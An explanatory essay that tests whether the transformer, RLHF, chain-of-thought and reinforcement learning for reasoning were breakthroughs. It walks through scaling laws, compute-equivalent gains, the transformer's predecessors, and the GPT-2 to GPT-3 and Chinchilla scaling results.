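# Were transformers, RLHF and chain-of-thought breakthroughs or incremental engineering?

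## The question, and five tests for calling an advance a breakthrough

Language models are computer programs that predict text, and they are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers largely agree on how this happened and disagree on what it implies: some cite four advances as proof that enlarging existing methods is enough, and others cite the same four as proof that it is not. The advances are:

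- The transformer (2017), a neural-network design that processes all the words of a passage at once, where its main predecessor read them one after another.
- Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (2017 to 2022). Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of instructions with good answers; RLHF trains it toward answers that people prefer.
- Chain-of-thought (2020 to 2022), the intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer.
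- Reinforcement learning for reasoning, or RLVR (2024 to 2026), which rewards a model when its worked answer passes an automatic check.

The pure-scaling view is that recent progress has come from giving existing general methods more compute and data, and that future progress will too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), comes close to this view when he describes the field's varied methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

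The new-ideas view is that progress has depended, and will depend, on a steady supply of new methods. On this view, extra compute improved results because someone had first found a method that could use it.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. A small experimental model may have a few million parameters, while a commercial system can have hundreds of billions or more. During training, the model's prediction for a passage is compared with the token that actually follows, and each parameter is shifted slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. People don't have to label the text, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer.

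Pretraining is this procedure carried out on a very large corpus. It is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards, including instruction tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The four advances belong to different stages. The transformer changed the network that pretraining works on, while chain-of-thought began as a way of wording the prompt and needed no training.

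Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 2023 budget that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses as a reference point.

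Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen, so lower is better. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that had learned nothing would give every token in its vocabulary equal probability, so with 50,257 tokens its loss would be ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A model that narrowed every choice to about 200 equally likely tokens would have a loss of 5.3. The figure of 200 is called the perplexity, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

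Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this floor, the irreducible loss, at 1.9 for the web text they used. The rest, the reducible loss, falls in a regular way as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. A common form is L = E + a·C^(−α), where L is the loss, E is the floor, C is compute, and a and α are constants. Values of α are small. With α = 0.10, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

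Pretraining loss describes the base model, so it doesn't measure what post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

### The five tests

People who call something a breakthrough may be praising its originality, its size or its consequences, and they seldom say which. Five questions help distinguish these meanings.

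1. *Novelty.* Was the idea new, or did it have close predecessors? The evidence is the earlier literature, and the difficulty is that predecessors multiply as one looks. The historian of science Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, remarked that further research makes it harder to say when oxygen was discovered or who first conceived of energy conservation, and that some historians had come to suspect the questions themselves. A more tractable version asks how much an inventor had to add to what colleagues had already published.

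2. *Size.* How large was the gain? Benchmark scores are a poor guide, since different techniques help on different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, faced this problem with techniques as unlike as better prompts and web browsing. They converted each improvement into a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

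3. *Trend.* Did progress speed up when the advance arrived? A large advance can leave a curve straight if the curve already consists of such advances. Breaks do occur. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's base models and found a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about 0.156 a year. But a break gives the date of a change and leaves its cause open. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, when developers were also spending more compute on each answer and using more reinforcement learning. One of the measures in that analysis, an index of machine-learning coding tasks, showed no acceleration.

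4. *Timing.* Would others soon have found it anyway? Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect. Near-simultaneous independent discovery suggests yes; a long period in which the ingredients lay around unused suggests no. Kuhn's example of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, adds a complication. At least two investigators developed it independently in the early 1740s, yet Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have hit on it. The idea that electricity was a fluid, which one might therefore bottle, had pointed the way. An invention can be close to inevitable once a certain idea is in circulation and very unlikely before.

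5. *Possibility.* Did it make something possible that more compute alone would not have? If the old method stops improving at some level, no budget will carry it further, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined. Other changes affect what a model is useful for more than how efficiently it learns. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts RLHF and RLVR among the changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This test is the hardest to settle by experiment, because researchers can rarely afford to run the old method at the budget where it might have caught up.

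### Compute-equivalent gain

The size test has an exact form when both methods follow scaling laws. Suppose the old method, trained with compute C, has reducible loss a·C^(−α), and the new method, trained with compute K, has reducible loss b·K^(−β). Both face the same irreducible loss, since that is a property of the text. To find how much compute the new method needs to match the old one, set the two equal:

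b·K^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for K gives

K = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β)

and the gain is the ratio of the old compute to the new:

C/K = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is (a/b)^(1/β) at every size, so the improvement is scale-invariant. A small cut in loss can still equal a large increase in compute. With both exponents at 0.10, a method that cuts the reducible loss by a tenth has the same effect as using about 2.9 times the compute.

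If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the gain rises tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in C. A method that gives a 5-fold gain at 10^17 FLOP would give a 50-fold gain at 10^22. On the graph Epoch AI uses, which plots capability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-invariant improvement shifts the line to the left and a scale-dependent one makes it steeper.

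C here is the old method's compute, but developers spend their budgets on the new method, whose compute is K. In terms of K, the same gain is (a/b)^(1/α)·K^(β/α−1). For these exponents, it grows as K^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold rise in K. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold rise takes about six and a half years, and the measured advantage over the old method would grow tenfold in that time even if nobody invented anything further.

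Real improvements of both types exist. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led language modelling before 2017, and fitted exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On their curves, the transformer's gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. They also trained a transformer without four later refinements, including newer ways of encoding word order and normalising signals inside the network. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and the four refinements together were worth a factor of only 1.33.

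These numbers are less reliable at large scales, because the models had at most 29 million parameters and a small error in an exponent grows quickly under extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their projection of the total gain at 2023 budgets ranged from 485 to 35,860.

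The gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. In the same study, the gain from mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, grows about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs but is a constant factor of 2 when they are compared with ordinary transformers. Any statement of a compute-equivalent gain therefore has to include the old method and the amount of compute.

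It also has to name the measure of performance. Pretraining loss doesn't help measure gains from post-training, so researchers use benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the benchmark scores of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate applies to those benchmarks, and other tasks could give a different figure.

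### Why the tests can disagree

Some of the conflicts between the tests arise because the gains from some methods grow with scale. Researchers usually try a new method on small models first, where these gains are smallest, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that people may overlook important methods for this reason. The same method can fail the size test in its first year and pass it easily five years later. Timing is independent of size, since an idea that three laboratories would have reached within months may still reduce the compute needed by a factor of a thousand. A change can also turn a base model into something the public can use without improving pretraining loss.

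Two older distinctions, one from the history of science and one from economic history, account for more of the disagreement. Kuhn held that a mature field spends most of its time on normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles using shared theories, instruments and standards. A paradigm, in his narrower sense, is an exemplary achievement that supplies both the puzzles and the model for solving them, and in a revolution a field replaces one paradigm with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* stresses that such a change differs from normal science in kind, not merely in speed. Large gains can therefore come from ordinary puzzle-solving. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macro-inventions from micro-inventions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), macro-inventions are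 radical discontinuities that can greatly increase the gains from further improvement, and micro-inventions are the incremental improvements themselves. A macro-invention may be a new combination of old ideas, so it can do badly on novelty. It may also have little effect at first. The car, in Econlib's example, needed rubber tires and many other small improvements before it changed transport. Macro-inventions achieve little without micro-inventions, and micro-inventions run into diminishing returns without new macro-inventions. If language models follow Mokyr's pattern, the credit for a given gain belongs jointly to the original idea and the engineering that followed, and a test that examines only one will miss part of the cause.

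## The transformer, 2017

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) as a system for translating English into German and French. The best translation systems of the time combined a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, with a newer mechanism called attention. The transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrent network.

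### How an LSTM reads a sentence

A recurrent network takes in a sentence one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, carries two lists of numbers: a memory c and a hidden state h, which the rest of the network uses for its predictions. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, set out the procedure compactly. At step t the network combines the vector for the new token with the previous hidden state and computes four things:

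- a forget gate f, which sets how much of the old memory to keep;
- an input gate i, which sets how much new content to write;
- an output gate o, which sets how much of the memory to expose;
- the candidate content ĉ itself.

It then updates the memory and the hidden state:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ ĉ_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication. If one component of the memory is 2.0, and the corresponding components of the forget gate, input gate and candidate are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. For "The dog barked", the network updates its memory this way for "The", then "dog", then "barked".

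This procedure has two weaknesses. The memory has a fixed size, so a name that appears at token 3 and matters at token 300 has to survive 297 updates. The steps also have to run in order, because the gates at each step depend on the hidden state from the previous one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, is sequential too, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Extra processors can't run the steps of one sentence in parallel. They can process several sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits how many when the sentences are long.

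### How self-attention replaces this

Self-attention lets each token draw directly on other tokens in the passage. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and values are the information it draws. For any one token, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the dot product of its query with every key, which gives one score per token.
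2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the number of components in a key.
3. Apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive weights adding up to 1.
4. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d)V

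Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the components of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, typical scores at the paper's d of 64 would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that learning then stalls, because small changes in the scores barely alter the weights.

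A small example with invented numbers and d = 2 shows the procedure for "The dog barked". In a language model, a mask prevents each token from using information from later tokens, because the model has to predict them.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weights on "The", "dog", "barked" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | (0.20, 3.22) |
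| barked | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.07, 0.62, 0.31 | (0.69, 3.09) |

In the last row, the query (2, 1) has dot products of 1, 4 and 3 with the three keys. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 2.12, and exponentiating gives 2.03, 16.92 and 8.34, which add up to 27.29. The weights are therefore 0.07, 0.62 and 0.31. The output is 0.07 × (1, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 4) + 0.31 × (2, 2), or about (0.69, 3.09). The vector for "barked" now contains a lot of information about the dog.

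No row of the table uses the output of another row, so a computer can calculate all three at once. Because the full text is available during training, the network can predict the second token from the first row, the third from the second row and the fourth from the third in a single pass. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 predictions per pass, and the number of sequential steps depends only on the number of layers. When a finished transformer writes text, however, it still has to produce each token before starting the next.

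Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations, which they called heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices. One head may connect a verb to its subject while another connects a pronoun to a name. Each head worked with 64 components instead of the 512 a single large head would have had, so the total computation stayed about the same. Attention also ignores word order, because a weighted sum is the same in any order, so the researchers added a position-dependent vector to each token at the start. After each attention step, a small conventional network processes every token separately. The full system stacks six such layers to encode the source sentence and six more to write the translation.

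A self-attention layer compares every token with every other, so for n tokens with vectors of d components its computation grows as n²·d, while a recurrent layer's grows as n·d². With d = 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document.

### Predecessors

Attention came from work on machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) tried to fix the LSTM's memory problem in neural translation systems, which at the time squeezed the source sentence into one vector and wrote the translation from that. They kept one vector for each source word instead. Before writing each new word, their system scored all the source vectors, turned the scores into weights with softmax and took the weighted sum. The 2017 transformer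 does the same calculation, except that it computes the scores with a dot product instead of a small neural network. On English-to-French translation, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The starting point was low, since the older statistical system Moses scored 33.30, but the gain of nearly nine points is much larger than any the transformer later brought.

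Cheng and colleagues then applied attention within a single sentence, called self-attention, but kept the LSTM. Later the same year, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) removed the recurrent network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their system judged whether one sentence follows from another, using dot-product attention between the two sentences and, in one version, within each of them. This version reached 86.8% accuracy with 582,000 parameters, against 86.3% for Cheng and colleagues' system with 3.4 million. It processed all words in parallel, but it could only classify pairs of sentences, not generate text. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the transformer paper, which credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention.

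Other groups had achieved parallel training with convolutional networks, which compute each token's vector from a small window of neighbours and widen that window by stacking layers. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) presented a convolutional translator without attention. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Facebook's AI laboratory published another convolutional translator in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017). It trained on all positions in parallel, added position vectors to the tokens, and used dot-product attention in every layer of the part that wrote the translation. This attention ran only from the translation to the source. Within each sentence, information still passed through the stacked windows, and six layers with windows of five tokens covered only 25 tokens.

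Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, traces the idea back much further, to networks he described in 1991. In these "fast weight" systems, one network continually rewrites the parameters of another while processing its input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved a precise version of the claim. Leave out the softmax, and the output for a token with query q is

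v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + v₃(k₃·q) = (v₁k₁^T + v₂k₂^T + v₃k₃^T)q = Wq

The keys and values now enter only through the matrix W, which the network can update by adding one term per token. In the example above, ignoring the √2, the matrix after three tokens is

W = [2 3; 10 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by the query (2, 1) gives (7, 22), the same as summing the values with the raw scores 1, 4 and 3. A network that updates W in this way is a 1991 fast weight system, apart from details of normalisation.

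The proof does not cover the 2017 transformer, because it uses the softmax. W has a fixed size, and Schlag and colleagues show that it can hold no more than d associations without interference, where d is the length of a key. The 2017 transformer stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. Schmidhuber's priority claim is therefore good for a family of simplified transformers but weaker for the 2017 design, which became widely used. His claim is even stronger for some recurrent networks that descend from this matrix and now compete with transformers.

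### What the 2017 paper added

By the spring of 2017, published systems had softmax attention, self-attention, attention without recurrence, position vectors and parallel training. Vaswani and colleagues say that theirs was the first system to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone. They also contributed the multiple heads and the division by √d. The heads seem to have been a useful refinement, since the score on the development data fell from 25.8 to 24.9 with a single head and to 25.4 with 32. Replacing their wave-shaped position vectors with learned ones, like those of Gehring and colleagues, made almost no difference.

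The main results were these:

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Gehring and colleagues | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture-of-experts system | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Gehring and colleagues, several models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
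| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The German result is clearer than the French one. In German, the base transformer, with 65 million parameters, beat every earlier system while using about a third as much compute as the least compute-intensive of them. In French it scored below the other systems in the table, though it also used far less compute. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the running text. At the lower score, the big model would still beat every earlier single model but not the best earlier ensemble.

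Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute by multiplying training time by the number of processors and by each processor's sustained speed. For the base model, twelve hours on eight processors, each running at 9.5 trillion operations a second, gives 3.3 × 10^18 operations. The figures measure machine time, so a network whose processors were often idle would have a high figure even if it did little arithmetic. Some of the transformer's reduction in compute came from its better fit with the hardware, and the comparison cannot separate this from faster learning per operation.

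A final experiment tested whether the design worked outside translation. With little tuning, a four-layer transformer learned to parse the grammar of English sentences. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3, close to the record of 91.7 for specialised parsers. Earlier recurrent systems of this kind had done poorly with so little data.

### Did progress jump?

The transformer modestly improved machine translation. The earlier single systems that "Attention Is All You Need" lists for English-to-German translation scored between 23.75 and 26.03 BLEU. The big transformer scored 2.4 points higher than the best of them, about the same as the gap between the best and the worst.

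Progress in language modelling looks more gradual. The usual benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about a million words for training, and researchers scored models by perplexity, where lower is better. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a method that counts five-word sequences scored 141, a plain recurrent network 129, an LSTM 115, and their LSTM with self-attention 108, or 102 with three layers. The best published scores fell at a roughly steady rate from at least 2014 through 2018, with no clear change when the first transformer language models appeared in late 2017 and 2018.

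The benchmark's steady record is evidence against a sudden break, but the benchmark was poorly suited to detecting one. By the formula C = 6ND, training a model with 10 million parameters for 100 passes over a million words takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, it would be small here. Steady progress can also hide the effect of a change in method, since the LSTM might have stopped improving if nothing had replaced it.

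Gundlach and colleagues tested the question more directly with a scaling experiment, training transformers and LSTMs on the same web text and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The smallest networks had 1.6 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. On the fitted curves, ten times the compute cuts a transformer's reducible loss by 19% but an LSTM's by only 14%. An LSTM therefore needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, they estimate a ratio of about 77. They cite two earlier estimates, one of 60 and one of between 20 and 50.

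How much to trust the 77 depends mainly on the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer at every size, while their largest transformer had 16. They chose one layer because earlier work had found it competitive in small models, and because two layers did worse at every size in their own runs and gave a flatter curve. Cheng and colleagues' plain LSTM also did no better with more layers, scoring 115 with either one or three. But Gundlach's networks were very small. In the largest LSTM, the table that turns 50,257 tokens into vectors takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. One layer may not be best for larger networks, and a deeper LSTM might catch up at compute budgets that nobody tested. The training signal in the LSTMs also ran back through just 32 tokens at a time, which may have made longer connections harder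 to learn.

Even the figure of 29 seems to rest partly on extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, by C = 6ND, but the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a reducible loss of 2.5 until about 8 × 10^17. In a harsher version of Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, which held no measured loss fixed, projected total gains for 2023 ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That version is too severe, because it also changes the predictions in the range where Gundlach and colleagues had data. Other researchers' results on slopes also conflict. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers in speech modelling, while several studies of other tasks found little difference between architectures.

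The roughly eightfold gain is well supported, and a gain of tens of times at 2017 levels of compute is likely. These figures count only arithmetic, not the time an LSTM loses by processing tokens in sequence, so the practical gain was larger for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips and a deadline. The evidence is consistent with a change that looked modest on 2017 benchmarks and became more valuable as training runs grew.

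### Could another design have done the same?

Recurrent networks have since returned in a form that trains in parallel. The old LSTM resists this because each gate passes the previous hidden state through a curved function. The newer networks make the update linear in the state:

S_t = A_t·S_(t−1) + B_t

where A_t and B_t depend on the current token but not on the previous state. Two steps then collapse into one, since S_2 = A_2A_1·S_0 + A_2B_1 + B_2. A computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Mamba, from a line of work on "state-space models", belongs to this family. So does Gated DeltaNet, which builds on the fast weight matrix: before it writes a new value under a key, it subtracts some of what the matrix already holds there, a correction that Schlag and colleagues had proposed for simplified transformers.

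The most direct later comparison of transformers with LSTMs uses xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 672 training runs of xLSTMs and ordinary transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the xLSTM needing less computation. When each network had the best size for its budget, loss depended on size in nearly the same way for both designs, but the xLSTM used less compute to combine tokens and so could have more parameters. Its advantage grew with the length of the text.

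That is far better evidence about large models than a comparison of 20-million-parameter networks, but it has limits. The study measured loss and did not test whether the models were better at any task, and its transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design without mixture-of-experts layers. The team includes the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter and several people at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Scaling experiments at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offer some independent support. According to a second-hand summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), they ranked a pure Gated DeltaNet above a pure transformer but a pure Mamba-2 below it, so the details of the recurrence evidently matter.

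Loss also doesn't reveal that the new recurrent networks, like the old ones, have a state of fixed size. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that lists many bits and later uses the 36th. An attention layer can look that bit up, but a recurrent layer must have kept it in its state, which will run out of room if there are enough bits. Recurrent layers are better suited to a program that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables and then outputs one of them, because they can apply each swap as it arrives. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. Merrill and colleagues proved that a network with both kinds of layer can handle a task that needs both abilities, and that under the same conjecture neither kind can do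 so alone.

Such hybrids have become common. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen and Kimi models that use Gated DeltaNet layers, and Granite and Nemotron models that use Mamba layers. According to *M²RNN* (2026), production models commonly use one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a model with that ratio and hundreds of billions of parameters. It also cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid beat both pure designs.

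The best-documented comparison is Merrill and colleagues' own. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers could only attend to a limited window of earlier text. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer training tokens and the same score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 to the transformer's 70.9 when both used the same method for extending their range, and 85.0 with a newer method. But it was behind in coding before the later stages of training, and slightly behind on short retrieval tests. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) also found that a transformer did better at closing brackets,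 where the answer depends on an earlier symbol still in the context.

So the exact 2017 design was not necessary. A network without softmax attention can match or beat a transformer on loss at 7 billion parameters, and most layers in a good hybrid can be recurrent. But two features seem hard to do without. One is training on all positions in parallel, which all these competitors do. The other is some way to look up earlier tokens directly, which is why most hybrids keep a few attention layers.

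This is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the transformer, because the competitors arrived years later and inherited much from it. The xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of small per-token network as the transformer, and Merrill and colleagues reused Olmo 3's training recipe almost unchanged. Their success shows that another architecture could work, but not that researchers in 2017 were about to find it. Work from 2016 and 2017 is better evidence on timing. Gehring and colleagues were one substitution away from a transformer, and Parikh and colleagues had already made that substitution for a simpler task.

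### Result on the five tests

1. *Novelty: moderate.* Nearly every part had a published precedent less than three years old. The new step was to remove recurrence and convolution from a complete translation system and find that it improved. In Mokyr's terms, this looks like a macro-invention assembled from existing parts.

2. *Size: large, and larger with scale.* Compared with the LSTM, the gain was about 8 in small models and probably some tens at the budgets of 2017. Compared with the best recurrent networks of 2025, there may be no gain at all.

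3. *Trend: no clear break.* German translation scores jumped by about two points, while Penn Treebank scores continued on their earlier path. Neither benchmark could have revealed an advantage that appears mainly in much larger models.

4. *Timing: others would probably have found something similar soon.* Two laboratories were publishing closely related systems within a year of the paper, and a delay of one or two years seems more likely than a delay of ten. This is a judgement from near misses, since nobody published the same design independently.

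5. *Possibility: yes for parallel training, no for this particular design.* The LSTM's loss was still falling in the largest runs of the scaling experiment, so more compute would have continued to improve it. But its steps must run in sequence, and a laboratory cannot shorten a sequence by buying more chips. Training at today's scale needed a way around that, and the transformer was the first of several to work well enough for general use.

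## Larger pretraining runs and better data, from GPT-2 to 2026

Parallel training let laboratories apply far more compute to a single design, and OpenAI soon did. Its step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the closest thing the field has to a test of size alone, so it is a useful comparison for advances that changed the method.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Both models are transformers that use only the decoder, the half of the 2017 design that generates text.

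| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Components in each token's vector | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | about 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Penn Treebank perplexity | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions), correct | 4.1% | 29.9% |
| French-to-English translation, BLEU | 11.5 | 39.2 |

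The compute figure for GPT-2 is based on *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer that equates 10^27 FLOP with training GPT-2 a million times.

For the last two rows, both models worked from few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples followed by a new case, such as several French sentences with English translations and then one without. The model continues the pattern, and its parameters don't change. GPT-2's developers had already used such prompts, so GPT-3's best-known feature was an old technique that now worked much better.

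The translation scores exaggerate the effect of size because GPT-2's developers had removed non-English pages from its training text, while about 7% of GPT-3's text was not in English. Brown and colleagues provided a fairer comparison by training eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each from the same mixture. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-2 in size, answered about 32% of questions correctly from few-shot prompts, and the largest answered 71%. In two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model was right about half the time and the largest was right every time. But even the largest model got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

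Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design for GPT-3, except that alternate layers restricted attention to nearby tokens. They did much more work on the training text. GPT-2's corpus came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and there were too few of these for a model a hundred times larger. The GPT-3 team took a general crawl of the web, trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled those in GPT-2's corpus, removed near-duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 therefore does badly on novelty, but it passes the possibility test because an almost unchanged network acquired useful abilities that smaller versions lacked.

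### The scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

OpenAI had reason to expect a large model to do well. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based on transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, as long as nothing else was holding the model back:

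L ∝ N^(−0.076)  L ∝ D^(−0.095)  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

By the last formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. These formulas include no minimum loss, so their exponents can't be compared directly with those for reducible loss. The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, the number in GPT-2. For people inclined to the pure-scaling view, this was strong evidence that design details had small effects and size had a large, predictable one.

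For each tenfold rise in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in the same study a model about 5.4 times larger and only about 1.9 times as much text. Laboratories followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was trained on 1.1.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold rise in compute. One of their three methods was to fit a formula with separate terms for the two:

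L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the floor, the second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. For Gopher, the second term is 0.052 and the third is 0.251, so most of its reducible loss came from too little text. The team then trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but used a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and almost five times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Its second and third terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which lowers the predicted loss from about 1.99 to 1.94.

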